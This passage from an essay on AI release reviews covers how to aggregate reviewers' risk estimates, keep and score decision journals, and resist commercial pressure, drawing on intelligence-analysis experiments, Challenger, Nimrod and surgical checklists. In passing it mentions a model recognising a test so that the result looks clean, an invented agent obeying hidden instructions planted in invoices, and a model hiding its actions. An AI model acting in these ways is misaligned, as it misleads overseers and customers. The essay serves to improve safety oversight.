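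In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people, so their paper is a closer look at one experiment rather than a second test. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked the most likely tribe, compared with 8 of 24 in the other group. Only 3 of the ACH group took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others.

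The written work also showed that few of the 25 ACH users followed the method. Only 5 relied on the negative ratings alone, and 9 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The experiment therefore arguably hardly tested Heuer's procedure. But these analysts had just had half a day of training and had written instructions in front of them, and a developer's staff would probably follow the method no more faithfully a week before a launch.

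Another objection is that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists from vaguer evidence, namely background checks and informants of varying reliability. People using ACH were no more coherent than the others. They were slightly less consistent when the same case came up again with the two hypotheses swapped, although the difference was only borderline significant.

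The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. When they judged an informant as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim still had about a third of the effect of a claim from a perfectly reliable informant. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a clean result from a test that the model had recognised as a test.

Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith, in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. Replacing the matrix with explicit probabilities may not improve judgments either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes's theorem, the rule used to calculate the 27% above. Neither method made people more accurate or better at handling related evidence. ACH users tended to treat two facts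 that always occurred together as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the connection obvious.

Teaching people to work with counts of cases, as in the earlier table of 1,000 models, looks more promising. In a 2015 experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, only 53% of analysts always chose the answer they had rated more likely across eight problems. After brief training with trees of such counts, 83% did. This gain in consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

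The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), 161 staff and students at a British university evaluated hypotheses using tables or plain text. Putting the hypotheses in rows reduced confirmation bias, but putting them in columns, as Heuer did, didn't. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so ACH may be correcting a bias that many analysts don't have.

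By contrast, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) works. But it also concluded that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which is a reason to drop ACH's distinctive focus on the latter.

### Why agencies taught it anyway

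After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls his own method of that name a "surprisingly effective, proven process". But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), found that agencies had made "little effort" to assess whether the techniques improved analysis. In interviews with managers and analysts in 2014, the researchers learned that none of the agencies involved routinely measured the effect.

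The few earlier tests had mixed results. In a 2000 study, testing hypotheses in a structured way markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and made little difference in another. Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This could be because the techniques broadened analysts' thinking, or because analysts chose them for questions that already had many possible answers.

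The agencies' reasoning was understandable, since the techniques seemed sensible, failure had been disastrous, and analysts had to do something. A developer is in much the same position after a bad launch and could just as easily adopt a matrix that nobody checks. Artner and colleagues warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises".

A matrix can still be useful as a list because it makes people write down the alternatives and notice which evidence fits all of them, and it leaves a record of what they considered. But the experiments don't support a developer using the totals at the bottom to make the decision.

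### Training people to resist bias

A developer could train its reviewers instead of changing the procedure. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a short course on 71 experts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment, and on 118 master's students. Everyone filled in a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and discussed a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They then filled in a second, similar questionnaire.

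The questions tested whether people would look for evidence that could prove an idea wrong or only for evidence that would support it. Both groups gave fewer biased answers after the training, though the analysts still answered more than a third of the questions in a biased way. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to their work.

The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of question. The analysts answered both questionnaires on the same day, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. The researchers also didn't measure whether the analysts' forecasts became more accurate, and someone who avoids one bias can still estimate a risk badly. However, they cite earlier research in which similar training carried over to decisions outside the classroom.

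The course took about 40 minutes, so a developer would lose little by trying it. The developer shouldn't expect reviewers to know who needs the course most, because most people in the experiment thought they were less biased than average, and their self-ratings were unrelated to how biased their answers were.

### Correcting and averaging the numbers

The largest gains in the 2018 experiment came from adjusting and combining the analysts' estimates after they were collected. Mandel and colleagues first corrected each person's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For instance, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each falls by 5 points. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first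 three people. A simpler correction, dividing each probability by the total, worked slightly better than the one Mandel and colleagues first used.

These gains are less impressive than they sound. Averaging made randomly generated numbers more accurate by a similar amount, because averages tend to be closer to the middle and none of the correct answers was extreme. Answering 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points. Ignoring all 12 facts and copying the tribes' population shares would have been off by 9.5, almost as good as 50 analysts combined, though it would have put the wrong tribe as the most likely. Averaging the analysts' answers did reflect some real knowledge, since it also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers didn't do.

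For a release decision, starting from base rates may be as valuable as averaging judgments. A reviewer who starts from the record of past models is already protected against the worst errors. Estimates that drift towards the middle of the probability scale can also do harm when the event is very rare. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and four reviewers say so, a fifth who vaguely says 10% raises the mean to about 2%.

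Rescaling estimates to add up to 100% matters most when reviewers estimate several outcomes. Suppose one reviewer gives a 70% chance of no incident, 30% of a minor one, 20% of a rollback and 10% of serious harm. These add up to 130%, so dividing each by 1.3 gives corrected estimates of 54%, 23%, 15% and 8%. There may be less to correct with only two outcomes. The British analysts' estimates that the man was friendly or hostile already added up to nearly 100%, although the Canadian graduates' estimates for two hypotheses added up to more.

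### Five reviewers, five numbers

Suppose five reviewers agree on what counts as a serious incident, so that they are all answering the same question. Each then privately estimates the chance that a model will cause one within 30 days. Their estimates are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

The mean of the five estimates is 15.4% and the median, the middle estimate, is 10%. A third option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 10%. The person combining the estimates converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

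The method used to combine the judgments could determine whether the model is released. A developer that considers a flawed release seven times as bad as a needless hold should hold the model back when the chance of a flaw exceeds 12.5%. Here, it would hold the model back if it used the mean and release it if it used either of the other methods. It should therefore choose the method before anyone sees the estimates.

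The methods also differ in how much one person can change the result:

| Method | Original estimates | The highest becomes 60% | The lowest becomes 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.4% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average by odds | 10% | 12% | 4% |

Averaging by odds gives near-certain estimates a lot of influence, so a manager eager to launch could cut the result by more than half with one very low number. The median is less sensitive to extreme estimates, but it would also stay at 10% if the most worried reviewer went up to 99%. The mean seems the better choice for a release review, because one reviewer's serious worry still raises it and a tiny estimate can't cancel that out. This preference is a judgment about whose errors to guard against, and the experiments with analysts didn't test it.

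Reviewers should give probabilities rather than votes, because a vote mixes disagreement about the size of a risk with disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. *Scientific Expertise and Risk Aggregation* (2022) separates the two for decisions such as whether to authorise a drug. A reviewer who puts the chance of harm at 10% might vote to hold the model back while another who puts it at 20% votes to release it, and nobody could tell why from the votes alone.

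### If the most senior person speaks first

Now suppose the reviewers discuss the model before writing down their estimates. The most senior reviewer opens by saying that the risk is about 5%, and each of the others moves halfway towards that figure. The estimates become 3.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and 22.5%.

The mean falls from 15.4% to 10.2%, below the stopping point of 12.5%, so the developer releases the model even though nobody has learned anything new about it. The senior person's original estimate now makes up 60% of the mean, and each of the others only 10%. If everyone's original errors were independent and similar in size, the new mean would be no more reliable than the mean of two or three people working separately.

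The group would also seem to agree more, because the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved from 38 points to 19. An executive might find that reassuring, whereas a 38-point gap would have been a good reason to ask what the most worried reviewer knew.

Speaking first can also sway a group against a launch. If the senior person had estimated 40%, the mean would have risen to 27.7% and the developer might have held back a sound model. The private notes that help a developer find its dissenters before a meeting would also prevent this problem in both cases, as long as each note includes a probability.

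### When one reviewer knows something the others don't

Private estimates keep reviewers' judgments independent, but they can also leave an important fact unshared, as happens in groups with a hidden profile. Suppose the reviewer at 40% has seen a log showing that the safeguards switch off under heavy traffic, which the developer expects on launch day. If the other four knew this, they might all say 40% or more. Using the mean of 15.4% would count their lower estimates as evidence that the safeguards will hold, even though they made those estimates without knowing about the log.

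Averaging also works poorly when each person has only part of the evidence. If two reviewers both start from a 10% chance of a flaw, and each sees a different warning sign that triples the odds, each will estimate 25%, and their average will also be 25%. If the warning signs are independent, someone who had seen both would put the chance at 50%. This may help explain why, in earlier work that Mandel and colleagues cite, intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious and became more accurate when researchers moved them closer to 0% or 100%. A developer would need a record of past forecasts to know how far to adjust new ones.

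A better approach is to collect reasons along with the numbers. Each reviewer could write down a probability, the fact that most influenced it and what would change their mind. Someone without a stake in the launch could then circulate the reasons without names, have the disputed facts checked and ask each reviewer for a second private estimate. The developer would combine only the second estimates and keep the first for comparison.

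A less worried reviewer may have the decisive fact. For example, the one at 2% may know that an engineer fixed the traffic problem yesterday. If so, the reviewer at 40% might drop to 5%, and the mean would fall to 8.4%. If the problem is still there, all five might end up at 40% or above. The mean of 15.4% may fairly summarize the group's uncertainty before anyone checks, but a test under heavy traffic could take an afternoon, and its two possible results call for opposite decisions.

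## Recording forecasts in a decision journal and scoring them

To find out whether its reviewers' estimates are any good, a developer has to write them down before the launch and compare them with what happens. It can do this in a decision journal. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* quotes Daniel Kahneman advising people to keep one because we tend to remember our reasoning as better than it was.

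### What an entry contains

Suppose the invented office agent from the pre-mortem example obeyed hidden instructions in 3 of its 300 test invoices, enough to rule out the original launch plan. The release meeting on 16 March chooses a limited launch, and someone writes this entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Launch to all business customers, without permission to change suppliers' bank details |
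| Other options | Launch with the permission; launch to 50 pilot customers; delay for four weeks; cancel |
| Reasons | The agent failed the invoice test, but criminals gain little from hidden text if it cannot change bank details |
| Forecasts | Rollback or emergency limits by 15 April: 5%. First serious bypass of the safeguards by 30 March: 10%; by 15 April: 25%; by 14 June: 50% |
| Dissent | The security engineer would delay, because the monitor checks only payments above €500. Puts the rollback at 30% and the three bypass dates at 40%, 60% and 80% |
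| Too bold if | Criminals obtain money through the agent by a route that the testers could have tried |
| Too cautious if | Nobody attacks the invoices by 14 June and a fifth of customers leave for lack of the feature |

The last row matters because a developer that records only incidents will learn only from launches that were too risky. The entry also needs to define its terms, because a vague forecast such as "some misuse is likely" can never turn out wrong. For example, it might define a "serious bypass" as any method, confirmed by the security team, that makes the agent pay somebody the customer has not approved.

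Nobody should edit a journal entry later. If the reviewers change their minds, they can add a new dated forecast next to the old one. Someone outside the launch team should judge which forecasts came true, since the forecasters would like to have been right.

A developer that holds a model back can't observe the incidents it avoided, but it can still make forecasts, such as a 60% chance that a rival will release an equally capable model within two months. If rivals keep releasing such models sooner than it expects, its delays are preventing less harm than it thinks.

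### How the Brier score works

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which Stone and Opel (2000) define in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average the score over many forecasts, and a lower average is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

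If the agent's launch ends in a rollback, the 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, and the engineer's 30% forecast scores 0.49, where lower is better. If there is no rollback, they score 0.0025 and 0.09. A confident forecast therefore loses much more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. The 5% forecast scores better on average if the real chance of a rollback is below 17.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, and the 30% forecast scores better above that.

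Suppose that there is no rollback, but a researcher finds a serious bypass on 2 April:

| Forecast | Meeting's forecast | Engineer's forecast | Outcome | Meeting's score | Engineer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback by 15 April | 5% | 30% | No | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Bypass by 30 March | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Bypass by 15 April | 25% | 60% | Yes | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Bypass by 14 June | 50% | 80% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.04 |
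| Average | | | | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The engineer scored better overall but worse on the rollback. Three of the four rows depend on a single date, so this is weak evidence that the engineer is the better forecaster.

Reviewers get the lowest (best) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A reviewer who believes the chance of an incident is 15% expects to score 0.1275 by saying so, 0.1375 by saying 5% and 0.15 by saying 30%. These differences are small, and on any one launch a reviewer who said 5% will probably score better than one who said 15%, because most launches have no incident.

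Stone and Opel explain that the score combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to give different forecasts to cases that turn out differently. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is almost perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If 15 in 100 launches end in an incident, a reviewer who says 15% every time is also calibrated but can't help anyone decide which models to hold back. Suppose a second reviewer says 60% for 20 of the launches, 12 of which go wrong, and 4% for the other 80, 3 of which go wrong. The developer should listen to the second reviewer, who is about as well calibrated and scores 0.08, better than the first reviewer's 0.13.

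Brier scores are of little use for judging forecasts of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero, although the two forecasts would justify very different precautions.

### Whether anyone has tested journals

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of decision journals. A claim circulates online that journaling makes forecasts about 19% more accurate, usually credited to a study in the journal *Behavioral Science & Policy*. In a September 2026 forum post, the maker of a journaling app reported searching for the study and finding only posts that cited one another. The journal's archive didn't contain it. The app maker would have benefited from finding the study, so it probably isn't easy to find, and a developer shouldn't rely on the figure.

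In the nearest randomised trial, *Decision Advisor*, Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle (2024) tested their organisation's own online tool, which helps people list their options, consider possible biases and estimate the value of each option. People facing a real decision either used the tool or simply wrote down which option they preferred. Up to six months later, tool users were less happy with their decisions, mainly because they felt more regret. They were also more likely to say they had put the decision off too long, even though the tool had made them more confident at the time.

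Only 194 of the 381 people who reached a decision answered the later survey, and feeling regret is not the same as having chosen badly. The tool also differs from a journal because nobody later compared forecasts with results. But it included many features of sensible journal templates, and they did not have the expected effect.

Writing seems to help people learn. Trainees who spent the last 15 minutes of each day writing about what they had learned did 23% better in the final test, according to Dawn's *Keeping a diary can improve your skills* (2014). Di Stefano, Francesca Gino and colleagues later tested the effect with other tasks in *Learning by Thinking* (2023). Journals have retracted other papers by Gino over concerns about their data. Even if the 23% result is sound, it comes from job training, where somebody already knows the right answers.

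### Memory and hindsight

The usual argument for writing forecasts down is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. When the students later tried to recall the probabilities they had given, their answers had moved towards what they believed had happened.

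Fischhoff's better-known experiments of 1975 used a different method. People read about an unfamiliar event, and some also learned how it had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it to have been more likely all along than the others did. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate this work. One, with 890 people, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. One of these, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the main comparison and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons.

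These failures weaken the claim that knowing an outcome always distorts judgment. They matter less for journals, because the people in the 1975 design had no earlier forecast to misremember. Even without hindsight bias, few people will remember six months and three launches later whether they said 10% or 20%, so a developer still has reason to write forecasts down.

### What feedback improves

A journal should help forecasters by showing them their mistakes. Stone and Opel tested this with 84 students who knew little about art history. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Some then saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it for a few minutes. Others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. Then everyone judged 100 new slides.

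On the hard slides, the students who had seen their graphs cut their overconfidence from 19 percentage points to 11 but became no better at telling the periods apart. The students who had heard the lecture raised their share of correct answers from 57% to 71% but remained just as overconfident, and on the easy slides their overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11.

For a developer, this suggests that sending reviewers their Brier scores could make their probabilities more realistic without making them better at spotting a flawed model. To get better at that, reviewers need to know what went wrong and which signs came before it. If the bypass of 2 April used a forged delivery note, that fact is probably more important to record in the journal than the score.

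Telling people only what happened can have mixed effects. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, had people predict inflation in 20 countries from ten years of figures. Half of them learned the true figure after each of the first ten predictions. In those ten predictions, the people given feedback overestimated inflation by 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for the others. They were still less overconfident in the last ten, when they got no feedback. But their predictions also became more erratic, so the average size of their errors did not fall. Reviewers might overreact to the last launch in the same way, raising a risk forecast from 5% to 40% after one bad month. In a second experiment, more frequent feedback worked no better, which is mildly encouraging for a developer with few launches.

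Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian analysts, whose job resembles a reviewer's, a commercial course of three to four hours with repeated tests, feedback and a form of pre-mortem. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number, and afterwards they were better calibrated. On true-or-false questions, they were underconfident to begin with and became more so. The course seems to have lowered their confidence in general, as a pre-mortem can. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

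Shorter training has had modest results at best. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found that under 30 minutes of practice slightly improved the scores of business students forecasting American football, and called the result a proof of concept. The gains from brief training in the forecasting tournaments on world politics now look less certain too. Hauenstein and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the first two of the four years, adjusting for question difficulty and when people answered, and found that the benefits of training shrank, vanished or in places reversed.

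The largest trial, *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025), followed more than 6,000 US firms, most of them small, for up to five years. About every six months, owners predicted their sales for the next three months and could win money for coming within 10% of the true figure. Only 18% of forecasts were that close, and forecasts were on average 16% too optimistic. Showing owners their recent sales raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and each extra $100 of prize money raised it by 0.9 points. Training and thinking through scenarios had no measurable effect, and none of the improvements lasted until the next survey.

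So owners who had their own sales figures at hand, and money at stake, learned very little. Among firms that answered at least eight times, lasting differences between firms explained more than 30% of the forecast errors, which means the same owners kept erring in the same direction. A journal would reveal a lasting bias of this kind in a launch team. Even if the team hasn't learned anything, whoever reads its next forecast could correct for the bias, much as transport planners do with uplifts.

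### Reviewing an entry together

The evidence is stronger for after-action reviews, in which people meet after an event to discuss what they expected, what happened, what went well and what they could improve. The US Army has used them for decades. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 people and found that reviews improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, a typical person or team with a review does better than about 75% of those without one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations, which would put the typical person or team with a review ahead of about 79% of those without one.

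These effects are large, but they don't come from journals. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded diaries kept alone because their definition requires at least two sources of information, such as several team members or one person and a video. Most of the rigorous studies also took place in training, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. A medical team practising newborn resuscitation can discuss its mistakes and try again the same afternoon, whereas a developer's next launch may be months away and involve a different kind of model.

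A journal could still make such a meeting more useful. QIC-WD notes that reviews work particularly well when people have an objective record of the event and don't have to rely on memory. Logs can provide that record for what happened after a launch, but everyone's expectations have to be recorded beforehand. The release meeting could therefore reopen its entry on 15 April and compare it with the incident log, even if nothing has gone wrong.

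Tannenbaum and Cerasoli point out that people become defensive and share less when they think an assessment could be used to punish them. Similarly, Kelly and Mandel report that intelligence analysts may express less certainty than they feel to avoid blame. If Brier scores affected bonuses, reviewers would have reason to avoid difficult questions or copy the most respected colleague's forecast. It seems safer to use the scores to correct future forecasts and keep them out of decisions about pay and promotion.

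### Why a few releases are not enough

Suppose a launch team forecasts a 5% chance of a serious incident before each release, when the true chance is 15%. There is a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that ten releases will pass without one, and in that case the team will look well calibrated or even too cautious.

How many releases would expose the error depends on how sure the developer wants to be. A common standard is to allow a 5% chance of rejecting the team's figure if it is right and to require an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 15%. The usual approximation for the number of releases is

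*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.05)]²

which comes to about 44. This is slightly too low, because incidents come in whole numbers and the approximation treats them as a smooth curve. The exact answer is 52 releases, with the rule that six or more incidents disprove the 5% claim. With 44 releases, the same rule would catch the error only 66% of the time.

A developer that updated its model five times a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would take more than ten years to make 52 releases. By then it would have different reviewers and very different models.

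Each release therefore needs many smaller forecasts. Reviewers could predict the date of the first serious bypass, how many accounts the developer will suspend in the first month, and what share of the monitor's alarms will be false. They can also predict test results before the tests run, such as whether the red team will find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours. Forecasts of test results resolve within days, so reviewers get feedback before launch. Weather forecasters, who are among the best-calibrated professionals, also get quick and regular feedback.

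Ten forecasts about one release provide less information than ten forecasts about separate releases, because a single weakness can make several of them wrong together. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.2, ten forecasts about one release carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent ones. The developer would then need about 15 releases, instead of 6, to match 52 independent forecasts. At five releases a year, that would take three years, which is slow but possible.

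Someone who predicts false alarms well may still misjudge the chance of a disaster, so a good record on small questions only indirectly supports a forecast on a large one. If several developers answered the same questions and pooled the results, they would learn sooner whether reviewers in general are too optimistic, though not whether a particular company's reviewers are.

### Lawsuits, publication and sealed copies

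A company's lawyers may want its staff to put less in writing. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, and a note that the security engineer had put the chance of a rollback at 30% would look bad if customers later lost money. Staff who worry about this may record lower numbers or have the real discussion only in person.

A record can also help a company in court. An essay also called *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Under the instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who did not know whether a flood had happened, 76% thought it too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who knew that it had, 57% found the city negligent, as did 56% of those who were also warned about hindsight bias. A dated forecast of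 5%, with the evidence behind it, might persuade a jury that an incident was hard to foresee, although the experiment did not test this. By the same standard, a forecast of 30% would count heavily against a developer that had launched anyway.

The smaller forecasts reduce this problem a little. A prediction that 200 accounts will need suspending is less damaging than a remark that "this could ruin somebody", and it is easier to check. Having the company's lawyers keep the journal might protect some of it, but could make it harder to access for the reviewers who are supposed to learn from it.

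Publishing the forecasts would let outsiders score them. Anthropic's Risk Reports already describe how much risk the company thinks remains, so adding dated probabilities would be a small change. A developer that published a 5% chance of a problem could not later claim to have expected it. However, publishing a forecast that somebody will probably get past a particular safeguard within two weeks would also show attackers where to start. Staff who know journalists will read their numbers may also choose reassuring ones.

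A sealed deposit avoids some of these difficulties. The developer gives a copy of the entry to an outside body, such as an auditor, which opens it on a fixed date, perhaps six months after launch. Alternatively, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long entry, but it would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Either way, attackers learn nothing in the meantime, and the developer can't change its forecasts unnoticed.

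Sealing the entry probably would not keep it out of court, since a judge could order the developer to hand over its own copy. Sealing also does not stop a developer from depositing an optimistic and a pessimistic entry and later revealing whichever matches the outcome. To prevent this, the outside body would have to accept only one entry per release and open every entry on its set date, including those for launches that went well.

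## How reviews become rituals under commercial pressure

A sealed forecast can show that reviewers foresaw a problem, but it can't make anyone delay a launch. A developer can hold a pre-mortem, hire a red team and stage a debate, then release the model on the planned day regardless of the findings. Few people intend reviews to become rituals. Commercial pressure makes delaying a release more expensive, and staff gradually change what they test, report and ask for.

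### Setting the launch date first

Announcing a launch date can change a decision without changing anyone's opinion of the model. In the first section's example, a developer that considered a flawed release four times as bad as a needless hold stopped the launch whenever the chance of a flaw exceeded 20%, so an alarm, which meant a 25% chance, was enough. Suppose the developer has since booked a conference hall and promised the model to customers, which makes a needless hold twice as bad as before. A flawed release is then only twice as bad as a needless hold, so the threshold rises to 33% and the same alarm no longer stops the launch.

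In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date. Employees said the company had invited them to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months, and recalled that some dangerous abilities were found only after two. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may well be true, since computers can now do in hours some of what testers used to do by hand, but a week-long review will still miss anything that takes a person two months to find.

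Testing late also limits what a developer can do about the results. If testers find a problem in the last week before release, the developer has no time to retrain the model and can only add a filter, postpone the launch or go ahead. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

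### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the rubber seals in the boosters would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least as warm as on the coldest previous launch, 53°F (12°C).

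NASA managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk among themselves. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, in favour of launching. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

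Engineers were used to showing that a launch was safe. The night before the Challenger launch, they felt they had to prove it was unsafe, which is much harder with little data. They also presented their data poorly, concentrating on launches with damaged seals. The effect of cold is visible only if the undamaged launches are included. All four of the coldest launches had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data available before the launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic seal failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F (about −1°C), and at around 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F (16°C).

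A better chart might have changed the decision to launch Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that damage to the seals seemed more normal to managers each time a shuttle came home safely, and that they had not knowingly gambled with lives. An AI developer could come to accept poor test results in the same way if it released several models with poor results on the same test and nothing went wrong.

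Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so another manager signed it. After McDonald told the commission about the argument, Thiokol took away much of his responsibility and restored it only when members of Congress protested.

### Findings that nobody owns

A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, the kind of written argument that Google DeepMind requires for its most capable models. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. But the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they wrote the safety case to document that conclusion.

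The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", many of them with only a vague note that further work was needed. Haddon-Cave found that BAE did not make this clear to the defence ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read the reports. The work was documented, discussed at a meeting and signed off, but nobody had made sure that the open hazards would be dealt with.

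AI developers are now adopting the same tool. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for success. It concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation. The Nimrod case shows that aviation's own safety cases can be poor.

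The question of who owns a finding has already come up at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, this left no single team with the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts fit an arrangement in which each risk has an expert owner, but a finding that involves more than one risk could still end up without one. For example, if a model hides its actions while it looks for software flaws, the cybersecurity lead may consider this a deception problem and leave it to somebody else.

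### Checklists and forms

In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on a 19-item surgical checklist they had tested in eight hospitals around the world. Before each operation, for example, the team had to confirm the patient's identity and discuss possible problems. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 afterwards, but had no comparison hospitals.

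Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals, before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth, but not with the halving that Haynes and colleagues had seen.

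The hospitals may have had less room to improve, or they may have filled in the form without doing the work. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas whose records showed 100% compliance. Teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13 steps due before the first cut, and no team carried out all of them. But the checklist seems to help when people use it properly. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when two Norwegian hospitals introduced it to their departments in random order.

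Gary Klein, who devised the pre-mortem, made a similar complaint about investment firms in *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, a paper he wrote with the former investors Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson. The three discussed it in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the Capital Allocators podcast. Their view is credible because they know the method and the industry, but it is weaker evidence than the surgical studies, which measured patient outcomes.

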